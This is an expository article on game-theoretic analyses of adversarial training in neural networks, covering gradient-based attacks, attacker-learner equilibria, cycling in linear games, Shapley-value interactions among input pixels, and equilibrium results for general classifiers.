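# Game-theoretic accounts of adversarially learned features in deep networks

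## Adversarial training and two kinds of game

Adversarial training is a method of making neural networks harder to fool by training them on examples that an algorithm has altered to make them fail. Networks trained this way rely on different features of their inputs than networks trained on unaltered examples, and researchers have used two separate branches of game theory to explain the difference. In the first, the algorithm that alters the inputs plays against the procedure that sets the network's parameters. In the second, researchers treat the parts of a single input, such as the pixels of a photograph, as members of a team and calculate how much of the network's output each member or group accounts for.

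### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs very slightly from one the network classifies correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks identical to a person. The network labels the original correctly and mislabels the copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and for every image and every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see.

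Ordinary noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues brought accuracy on handwritten digits down to zero with changes whose standard deviation was only about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

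In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple account of why small changes to an input can greatly change a network's output. If a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the sum increases each time an input with a positive weight is raised by a small amount ε or one with a negative weight is lowered by ε. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total increase is εmn. For 10,000 pixels, weights of about 0.1 and changes of 0.01, each pixel contributes only 0.001, but the sum increases by 10. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

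The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. For images this is usually the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Another choice is the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. The budget is a crude proxy for "too small to matter to a person". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could succeed.

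To find a damaging change within the budget, the attacker needs something to increase. That quantity is the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. (The common version, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability.) The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out. Then it repeats:

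$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label, α for the step size and Π for the projection back into the allowed set. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε.

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but a higher one may exist nearby. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it does not rule out an isolated higher maximum.

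### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner problem is to find, for each example x with label y, the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to choose the parameters θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of examples and then takes one ordinary training step on the altered batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions, since they have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but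 the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

Adversarial training depends on using worst-case perturbations. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by their one-step attack, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Robust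 accuracy therefore depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack could lower it further. Network size also mattered, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class.

### Attacker and learner as opponents

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, divides it into a non-cooperative branch, where individual players choose strategies, and a cooperative branch, which starts from groups of players and what each group can obtain. Adversarial training fits the non-cooperative branch. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, describe it as a game in which the attacker chooses a rule that assigns a perturbation to every example and the learner chooses a model. The attacker's payoff is the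 expected loss on the altered data, and the learner's payoff is the negative of that. The game is therefore zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

A player's best response is the choice that serves it best against the opponent's current choice. PGD approximates the attacker's best response to the current network, and a training step moves the learner toward its best response to the current attack. Balcan and colleagues therefore model adversarial training as two players taking turns to best-respond. They prove that this process can fail to converge, even for a linear classifier.

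If it does settle, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines the simplest kind, a pure equilibrium, as a classifier and an attack that are best responses to each other. Neither player randomizes in a pure equilibrium, while in a mixed equilibrium the players may choose at random, with probabilities chosen in advance.

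*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example that shows why the distinction matters. The inputs are points on a line. Half the data has label −1 and sits at position 0. The other half has label +1 and is split evenly between positions −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. The learner has two rules. Rule A labels points left of −½ as +1 and all others as −1. Rule B labels points right of ½ as +1 and all others as −1. Without an attack, each rule mislabels a quarter of the data.

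The attacker can always move the points labelled +1 to position 0, where both rules get them wrong. That costs the learner half the data whatever it does. The contest is over the points that start at 0, which the attacker can send left or right. The total error rates are:

| | Attacker sends them to −1 | Attacker sends them to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner uses rule A | 1 | ½ |
| Learner uses rule B | ½ | 1 |

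No cell is a pure equilibrium. If the learner uses rule A, the attacker does best by sending the points left. The learner then does better with rule B, against which the attacker does best by sending the points right, and this leads the learner back to rule A. If each side instead chooses between its two options by tossing a fair coin, the error rate is ¾ and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is the mixed equilibrium.

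The same table shows what it means to move first. A learner who must commit to one rule while the attacker watches suffers an error rate of 1. If the attacker has to commit to one direction and the learner watches, the rate is only ½. Moving second is an advantage, and random choice removes it, because either order then gives ¾. (The figure depends on the learner having only these two rules. A rule that answered +1 everywhere would err on just half the data under any attack.)

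In the min-max objective, the learner moves first by committing to θ, and the attacker then picks δ with full knowledge of the network. Swapping the min and the max gives a game in which the attacker moves first, and the value of this game is never higher than that of the original. If the two values are equal and each player has an optimal choice when moving first, those two choices form an equilibrium.

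Theorems about the zero-sum game describe an idealised version of adversarial training. In practice, people care about the number of wrong answers, but that number changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow, so both players work with a smooth loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show how this can mislead the attacker. Suppose a network has ten classes, and one perturbation leaves it with 11% on the correct class, 9% on one wrong class and 10% on each of the others. The answer is still correct, but the cross-entropy is about 2.2. Another perturbation puts 49% on the correct class and 51% on a wrong one, which makes the answer wrong but gives a cross-entropy of only about 0.7. An attacker that maximises the loss will pick the first perturbation, which is harmless. Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead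 maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, while the learner still minimises cross-entropy, so the two payoffs no longer cancel. On CIFAR-10 their attack matched AutoAttack, a strong and much more complicated one, which suggests that the objection matters in practice.

### Input variables as players

The cooperative game has different players, and is defined by a function v that gives the payoff each group S of players can secure. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) apply this to a trained network. The players are the input variables, such as the n pixels of an image. The payoff v(S) is the network's output when the variables outside S are masked, meaning replaced by a baseline value. Ren and colleagues use each variable's average over many images as the baseline, and the log probability of one chosen class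 as the output.

The best-known way of dividing the total payoff among the players is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For variable i the formula is:

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

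The bracket is the change in output when i joins the group S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all n variables arrive in random order.

Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" depends on two patches of a photograph, one showing an ear and one showing whiskers. The score is 1 with both masked, 2 with only the ear shown, 3 with only the whiskers shown, and 7 with both shown. If the ear is revealed first, it adds 1 and the whiskers then add 5. If the whiskers are revealed first, they add 2 and the ear then adds 4. The Shapley value averages each patch's contribution over the two orders, which gives the ear (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and the whiskers (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. These values add up to 6, the rise in score from the fully masked image to the full one. This property, called efficiency, is one reason researchers regard the Shapley value as a fair division.

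The Shapley value also hides how the two patches interact. Separately they add 1 and 2, but together they add 6. The extra 3 is an interaction, an effect that the patches produce only jointly, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Ren and colleagues therefore measure the interactions between pairs of pixels directly, varying how many other pixels are visible.

A "player" in this second game is something that can be present or absent, such as a pixel. Pixels make no choices and have no interest in the outcome, so they do not compete. Researchers use this cooperative game to study how the parts of one input combine to produce a trained network's output, whereas the game between attacker and learner covers a whole data distribution and is used to study which model training should produce. An attack is a move in that game. In the cooperative game, an attack changes the pixels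 and therefore v, so the researcher compares the game for the original image with the game for the altered one. Proving that attacker and learner have an equilibrium does not show how pixels work together, and a measured interaction is no evidence that training has reached an equilibrium.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Both lines of work claim to explain the features that adversarial training produces, but they do not always use "feature" in the same sense.

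In work on the attacker and the learner, a feature is usually a pattern in the data that predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define it as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive even when the attacker changes each input as harmfully as the budget allows. A useful but non-robust feature helps on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can make it mislead the network. Balcan and colleagues have a simpler version for single input variables. If a variable averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can swap the two averages, so that the variable points to the wrong class. Averages of +1 and −1 would shrink only to +0.8 and −0.8, and the variable would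 remain informative. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget as well as the data.

Ren and colleagues treat a feature as a set of input parts that act jointly on the output, like the ear and the whiskers above. Their conclusion that adversarially learned features are mostly local shapes is therefore about how pixels combine inside a given network. Such a joint effect need not predict the label across a dataset, and it may even lower the score of the correct class in a particular image.

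People who study the inside of networks often use "feature" for a direction in a layer's activations, the list of numbers that the layer computes from an input. A direction can be a single unit or a weighted combination of units. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single units, then did the same for random directions, and found that the images in each group looked alike in some meaningful way in both cases. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. Later work on superposition starts from the related idea that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap.

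The meanings can coincide. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a network's last hidden layer as the features it uses, and each activation is also a function of the input that may predict the label. But a direction can be easy to interpret and useless for the task, and a pattern can predict the label well even if no person would recognise it.

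## A linear game where alternating training cycles and the equilibrium is robust

Balcan and colleagues study a game between attacker and learner that is simple enough to solve. The learner can choose only a linear classifier, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. The game has an equilibrium in which the classifier gives no weight to non-robust features, but alternating best responses may never reach it.

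### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The game builds on a data distribution from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), on which very accurate classifiers are easy to attack. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input variable, x₁, equals y with probability p (say 0.95) and −y otherwise. Each of the other d variables follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

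A single weak variable barely predicts the label, but the average of all of them predicts it well because its variance is only 1/d. With 10,000 weak variables and η = 0.03, the average's expected value is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move every weak variable by 2η against the label, which puts the expected value three standard deviations on the wrong side and reduces accuracy to below 1%. The same attack barely affects x₁, whose values are +1 and −1.

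Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier, linear or not, faces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on this data. If the attacker's budget is at least 2η, robust accuracy is at most p/(1−p) times the error rate on clean data. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The factor arises because the weak variables have the same distribution in attacked examples of class +1 as in clean examples of class −1. The two groups differ only in x₁, which is +1 in 95% of the attacked examples and 5% of the clean ones. A classifier that is nearly always right on clean data must predict −1 even for most of that 5%, so it also wrongly predicts −1 for most of the attacked examples. More training data cannot help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate on both clean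 and attacked data.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, which supports the idea that the weakly correlated pixels caused the vulnerability.

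### The payoff and the assumptions

Balcan and colleagues drop the normal distributions and allow the variables to have almost any shape. They call the result the Symmetric Linear Adversarial Robustness game. The attacker's perturbation rule δ may change each variable by at most ε, the learner's choice is a weight vector w, and the payoff to the attacker is:

$$U(\delta, w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top(x + \delta(x,y))\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

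This is the objective of a soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear classifiers. The expression y·wᵀ(x + δ) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. The first term, the hinge loss, is zero when the margin is at least 1 and grows steadily as the margin falls below that. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This penalty gives the learner exactly one best response to any attack.

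The theorems need two assumptions about the data. Each variable's mean must be symmetric between the classes, so variable i averages μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1. The variables must also be independent of each other given the label.

A feature in this game is a single input variable, and it is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε. This matches Ilyas and colleagues' definition, applied to one variable at a time. Balcan and colleagues point out two cases where the definition is misleading because it depends only on means. If the class means are 2.1ε apart, the feature counts as robust, although the attacker may be able to make the two distributions almost coincide. If the classes have the same mean but very different shapes, the feature counts as non-robust, although no small shift would make them look alike. A linear classifier could not use the difference in shape anyway.

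### Why the weights keep changing sign

Against a linear classifier, the attacker's best response has a simple formula. It moves each variable by the full budget in the direction that lowers the margin:

$$\delta_i(x,y) = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

The shift is the same for every example in a class, so the attack moves each class as a block.

In this example, a non-robust feature has a mean of 0.01 in class +1, and ε is 0.02. The table shows class +1 (class −1 is its mirror image).

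| Round | Weight before the attack | Attacker's shift | Mean after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | negative |
| 2 | negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | positive |
| 3 | positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | negative |

Each attack starts from the original data, so the shifts do not build up. In round 2 the attacker counters a negative weight, which makes the feature three times as informative as it was originally, and the learner responds by switching to a positive weight.

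The learner's weight on a feature follows the sign of the feature's mean because a weight of the wrong sign would lower the margin on average. The hinge loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing a feature with its mean cannot raise the expected loss. Because the features are independent, we can apply this argument to one feature at a time. Setting a wrong-signed weight to zero therefore does not raise the expected loss, and it lowers the penalty.

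The changes of sign do not by themselves rule out convergence, because the swings could shrink to nothing. Balcan and colleagues therefore also prove that the learner keeps relying on non-robust features. They use data like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one variable that matches the label with probability p and many weak ones of any shape, and they assume that ε is more than twice each weak mean. Under further conditions on p, λ and the variances, the weak features account for at least this share of the squared length of w in every round:

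$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \sum_j (\mu_j + \varepsilon)^2}$$

With 2,000 weak features of mean 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives about 35%.

The weights cannot converge. If they did, the change from one round to the next would shrink to zero. Since the non-robust weights cannot keep the same sign, they would shrink to zero as well. They make up a fixed share of the total, so the whole weight vector would also shrink to zero, but Balcan and colleagues prove a positive lower bound on its length.

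The theorem's conditions are demanding. Even with unlimited weak features, λ must exceed σ²/(2(1−p)²), where σ² is a weighted average of the features' variances. For σ = 1 and p = 0.7, λ must be above 5.6, which is a very heavy penalty. The paper's synthetic experiment uses λ = 0.01 and does not meet the conditions, but the weights still fluctuate, so cycling is evidently more common than the theorem guarantees.

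### An equilibrium that cancels the weak features

At the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker uses only part of its budget on the non-robust features. In the example above, it shifts class +1 by −0.01 instead of −0.02. The feature's mean is then zero in both classes, so the learner's best response is to give it a weight of zero. At that weight, the feature doesn't affect the loss, so the attacker cannot gain by changing its shift.

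For robust features, the attacker uses the full budget. A feature with a positive mean still has a positive mean after the attack, so the learner never gives it a negative weight, and the full shift against the label remains a best response. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so a pure equilibrium exists. The standard minimax theorems do not prove this, because they require the payoff to be concave in the attacker's choice, and the hinge loss is convex in it.

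The usual worst-case formula does not give this attack. At a weight of zero, it gives no shift, which would leave a mean of 0.01, and the learner could do better by returning to a positive weight. A full shift would leave a mean of −0.01, and the learner could do better with a negative weight. All three shifts are equally good for the attacker when the weight is zero, but only the intermediate shift used in this attack leaves the learner with no better option. PGD would not find it either, because the loss has no gradient with respect to a variable whose weight is zero.

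In the earlier coin-tossing example, the attacker had to randomise to remove the learner's incentive to switch. Here an intermediate shift removes that incentive without randomness, whereas both players can randomise in the more general existence theorem of Meunier and colleagues.

Balcan and colleagues prove that no equilibrium uses non-robust features. Suppose a non-robust feature had a non-zero weight wᵢ at equilibrium. On any example with a positive loss, the attacker must use the full worst-case shift, so the feature changes the margin by y·wᵢxᵢ − ε|wᵢ|. This change averages at most |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε), which is zero or less. Examples with zero loss need a longer argument, because several attacks may be equally good there, but the conclusion is the same. Dropping the feature would reduce the penalty without raising the expected loss, so the learner was not playing a best response.

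The equilibrium classifier is also unique. Suppose that there are two equilibria, with classifiers u and v and attacks δᵤ and δᵥ. Since each player is best-responding in both,

$$U(\delta_v,u) \le U(\delta_u,u) \le U(\delta_u,v) \le U(\delta_v,v) \le U(\delta_v,u)$$

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all the values are equal. Both u and v are then best responses to δᵤ, and since the learner has only one best response, u = v. The proof does not show that the attack is unique.

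In these theorems, "robust" means only that the classifier gives no weight to non-robust features. A robust classifier can still be inaccurate. If the budget is so large that every feature is non-robust, all the weights are zero and the classifier cannot distinguish the classes.

### Optimal Adversarial Training

Since the best attack has a formula, the learner can put it directly into the loss. Balcan and colleagues call this Optimal Adversarial Training. The attack lowers every margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, so the learner's problem becomes an ordinary minimisation:

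$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

Both methods use the same attack. Alternating training holds it fixed while the learner updates the weights in response, whereas in the new objective the attack changes as soon as the weights do.

For the feature with mean 0.01 and a budget of 0.02, a positive weight of size a adds 0.01a to the average margin, but the attack subtracts 0.02a, a net loss of 0.01a. A negative weight of the same size loses 0.03a. The best weight is therefore zero, and Balcan and colleagues prove that the solution gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. This solution is the equilibrium classifier, because the learner's equilibrium choice in any zero-sum game minimises its worst-case loss, and here the penalty on the weights ensures there is only one minimum.

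The zeros depend on how the budget limits the attack. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, compare training against ℓ∞ attacks to the Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. They compare training against ℓ2 attacks to ridge regression, which shrinks weights but does not usually remove them. The clean division between features the learner keeps and those it drops therefore comes partly from limiting the change to each variable separately.

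Ribeiro and colleagues also show that linear adversarial training is practical on large problems. They used a solver designed for linear adversarial training with squared error to predict a trait in 504 wheat lines from whole-genome data. The solver finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not converged after a day. The model explained about 35% of the variance in the trait, compared with 38% for a Lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation.

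### Tests on synthetic data and handwritten digits

In their synthetic test, Balcan and colleagues used one feature that matched the label with probability 0.7 and about 2,000 weak features with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker's budget was 0.02. They trained for 50 rounds on 10,000 examples and tested on 1,000. Robust accuracy can be computed exactly here, because an attacker can change a linear classifier's prediction only if the example lies within the budget of the decision boundary.

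| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating adversarial training | 100% | 0% |
| Optimal Adversarial Training | 70% | 70% |

The 70% is the reliability of the first feature. Optimal Adversarial Training left small weights on the weak features, which Balcan and colleagues attribute to using stochastic gradient descent instead of solving the problem exactly.

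Alternating training kept perfect clean accuracy while its weights changed sign because the final weights had mixed signs and the larger positive ones decided the answer on clean data. If all the weak weights had been negative at once, the classifier would have gotten nearly every clean example wrong. The cycle can produce mixed signs if some features are a step ahead of others. Features whose weight was negative have a mean of 0.03 after the attack, and those whose weight was positive have a mean of −0.01, so the new positive weights are about three times as large as the negative ones. Under attack, the weak features fail together because the attack removes at least twice as much margin as they supply on average.

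Since this data was built to contain the problem, the test on MNIST digits is more informative. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate 0s from 1s, using 8,000 training images, 1,500 test images and five gradient steps per round. The perturbation budget was 64/255, about a quarter of the pixel range. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with Optimal Adversarial Training, compared with about 20% with alternating training. The weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round in alternating training.

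At a budget of 96/255, Optimal Adversarial Training still had about 50% robust accuracy, while alternating training had none. Both had none at 128/255, which is just over half the pixel range and so enough to defeat any classifier.

### One gradient step per attack

The cycling theorem assumes that the learner finds its exact best response before the attacker moves again. In the usual procedure of Mądry and colleagues, the learner takes only one gradient step per attack.

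Balcan and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the number of gradient steps per attack on the MNIST task. With one step, alternating training and Optimal Adversarial Training had similar robust accuracy. Alternating training's accuracy fell by 10% with a second step and by almost 20% with a third, while Optimal Adversarial Training's rose slightly with more steps.

The gradients explain the result. In Optimal Adversarial Training, an example with positive loss contributes −yx + ε·sign(w) to the gradient. This equals −y(x + δ), where δ is the worst-case attack on the current weights. The example contributes the same amount in alternating training on the first step after each attack, so that step is identical in both methods. On later steps, alternating training uses an attack computed for earlier weights.

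In the running example, a positive weight drifts down at a rate proportional to 0.01, and a negative weight drifts up at a rate proportional to 0.03. The weight moves toward zero from either side and then jitters around it, by less and less if the steps shrink. (These rates count only examples with positive loss and leave out the penalty, which also pulls the weight toward zero.)

A related theorem shows that thorough retraining can be slow even when the learner remembers every past attack. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) consider a learner that may choose any linear classifier that correctly classifies the original data and every attacked example so far. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a given distance between the data and the decision boundary grows exponentially with the number of input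 variables. If the learner instead takes one gradient step per attack, each step follows a downhill direction of the worst-case loss, and the number of rounds is polynomial in the relevant quantities.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that one-step training also converges to a particular classifier. Against ℓ2 attacks, the direction of the weights converges to that of the linear boundary farthest from its nearest training example. With a suitable budget, the error after T steps shrinks roughly like 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training.

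Both papers assume that a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly even after the attack. Balcan and colleagues' game does not make this assumption, so the two papers' results do not contradict the cycling theorem. But together with the MNIST test, they suggest that cycling is mainly a risk when training runs too long against an outdated attack. The equilibrium results are more relevant to normal practice, because one-step training lowers the same worst-case loss that the equilibrium classifier minimises.

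One-step training can still fail when several attacks are equally harmful. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a result by Latorre and colleagues (2023) that a gradient step against just one of the tied attacks can raise the worst-case loss. In the linear game, such ties occur whenever a weight is zero. A step against the full negative or full positive shift would give the weight the same sign as the shift. The equilibrium attack is the tied attack for which a gradient step leaves the weight at zero.

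### How far the linear game applies to deep networks

Deep networks lack the two properties that make the game solvable. *AT-Field* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that the features in a deep classifier depend on each other and that no formula gives the worst attack. The first objection affects the proofs directly, because they rely on independence to judge each feature separately. With dependent features, one that is non-robust by itself might still be worth keeping if it cancels noise in another. The second affects Optimal Adversarial Training, and Balcan and colleagues leave its extension to neural networks as an open problem.

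Xu and colleagues propose a different source of cycling. If an attacked image of one class looks to the network like a clean image of another, training on a batch with one of them can undo the effect of training on a batch with the other. They therefore put such pairs in the same batch. Compared with the method they built on, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.25% to 83.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 48.58%. These gains are small, and the argument relies on a linear approximation to the loss, so the paper is weak evidence that this kind of cycling is a major obstacle.

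Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, found a closer parallel to a learner that adapts too well to past attacks. Deep networks often show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in adversarial training keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this happened whenever they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but not when they left the rate alone. Larger cuts made it worse.

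To find out what the network was learning, Wang and colleagues saved attacked training images that it had misclassified at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and tested later versions of the network on them. The later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not been cut, but most of them if it had. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller steps let the network memorise non-robust features in the attacked training images and link them to the wrong classes, which gives the attacker new ways to fool the network on test images.

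This memorisation depends on a limited set of training images, whereas the linear cycle occurs even when the learner has access to the whole data distribution. The experiments therefore do not confirm the cycling theorem for deep networks, but they show that a learner can lose robustness by fitting particular attacks too closely. For one nonlinear model, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that adversarial training leads the network to learn robust features when the data has a suitable structure.

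## Equilibria for general classifiers

Deep networks are not linear, so researchers have also studied games in which the learner can choose from much wider sets of classifiers. Whether these games have an equilibrium depends on which classifiers the learner may use, how attacks are penalised, whether the players may randomise and whether the game is zero-sum. Most of the theorems treat a classifier only as a map from inputs to labels, so two networks that always assign the same labels count as the same choice, even if their hidden layers represent different features.

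### Which classifiers the learner may use

The one-dimensional example of Meunier and colleagues has no pure equilibrium, but only because the learner is limited to two rules. Suppose the learner can also answer −1 everywhere and does so, while the attacker moves all the points labelled +1 to 0, where those labelled −1 already are. The two classes coincide, so every classifier errs on half the data and the learner cannot gain by switching. The constant rule errs on half the data under any attack, so the attacker cannot gain either. This is therefore a pure equilibrium in which the classifier uses no features.

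Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that a pure equilibrium exists in two-class problems if the payoff is the error rate and the learner may use a decision region of any shape. In this equilibrium, the attacker shifts the distribution of each class, within the budget, to make the two classes as hard to tell apart as possible. The learner plays the most accurate classifier for the shifted data.

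The attacker can pair examples from opposite classes that lie within 2ε of each other and move both to their midpoint, where any deterministic classifier gets one of them wrong. If the classes are equally common and a fraction m of each can be paired, the lowest possible error rate is m/2. In the example above, every point has a partner, so m = 1 and the error rate is ½. The theorem gives the best achievable predictions, but a network may be unable to represent them or may not learn them in training.

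*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) instead keeps the classifier fixed. The attacker and defender simultaneously add vectors to the input, each with an ℓ2 length of at most ε. The attacker can choose a different vector for each input, but the defender must use the same vector, or draw from the same distribution of vectors, for every input. The payoff depends on whether the label changes under a linear approximation to the classifier around the original input.

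For a linear function, the attacker's and defender's changes add up, so whatever the defender does, the attacker's best move is to go the full distance ε along the gradient toward the boundary. This is the ℓ2 form of the fast gradient attack. The defender's best response is the shift that protects the largest share of the data against this attack. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the budget is 1 and there are two examples, at 1.8 and −0.5. Without a defence, the attacker can push the second example across the boundary to 0.5. If the defender shifts every input by −0.6, the attacked points end up at 0.2 and −0.1, both on the correct side. If the examples are at 0.5 and −0.5 instead, any shift that protects one leaves the other exposed.

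Pal and Vidal call the equilibrium defence "randomised smoothing" because it draws at random from the best shifts. The term usually means adding Gaussian noise, which their defence does not do. The randomness is unnecessary, since a single best shift does equally well.

On pairs of MNIST digits, the defence raised accuracy under the fast gradient attack from 53.3% to 71.2%. These figures come from the linear approximation, not the network's actual predictions. In the paper's NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer noted that the two kinds of accuracy differed by up to 37.9 percentage points, and that PGD was the much stronger attack when accuracy was measured on actual predictions. The theory also requires that no example lie within 2ε of a bend in the decision boundary. Pal and Vidal argue that the bends have zero volume, but another reviewer objected that the region near them could still cover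 much of the input space. The network never changes, so this equilibrium does not explain which features adversarial training produces.

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, study an attacker who knows only what kind of model the target is. They train a network to generate perturbations against a classifier that is trained at the same time. An equilibrium exists if the loss and the learner's set of classifiers are both convex. The set is convex if averaging the scores of any two allowed classifiers gives another allowed classifier. The learner then does not need to randomise between classifiers, because the averaged classifier's loss is never more than the average of the two losses.

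The set of all functions and the set of linear classifiers on a fixed list of features are both convex, but the set of networks with a given architecture is not. The theorem can therefore describe how a learner weights features chosen in advance, but not how a network learns new ones. For logistic regression, Bose and colleagues show that the full worst-case shift is an equilibrium attack if no weight is zero. The robust equilibrium of Balcan and colleagues gives non-robust features zero weight, so it fails this condition whenever such features exist.

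### What an attack costs

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues show in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that even a small penalty for attacking can remove a pure equilibrium. They first consider attacks with no penalty. Suppose two classes form equal bell curves on a line, with centres at −2 and 2, and the attacker can move each point by at most 1. Moving every point by 1 toward the other class shifts the centres to −1 and 1, but the best boundary is still 0, so neither player has a reason to change. Many of these moves don't change how a point is classified, because the point is too far from the boundary to cross it.

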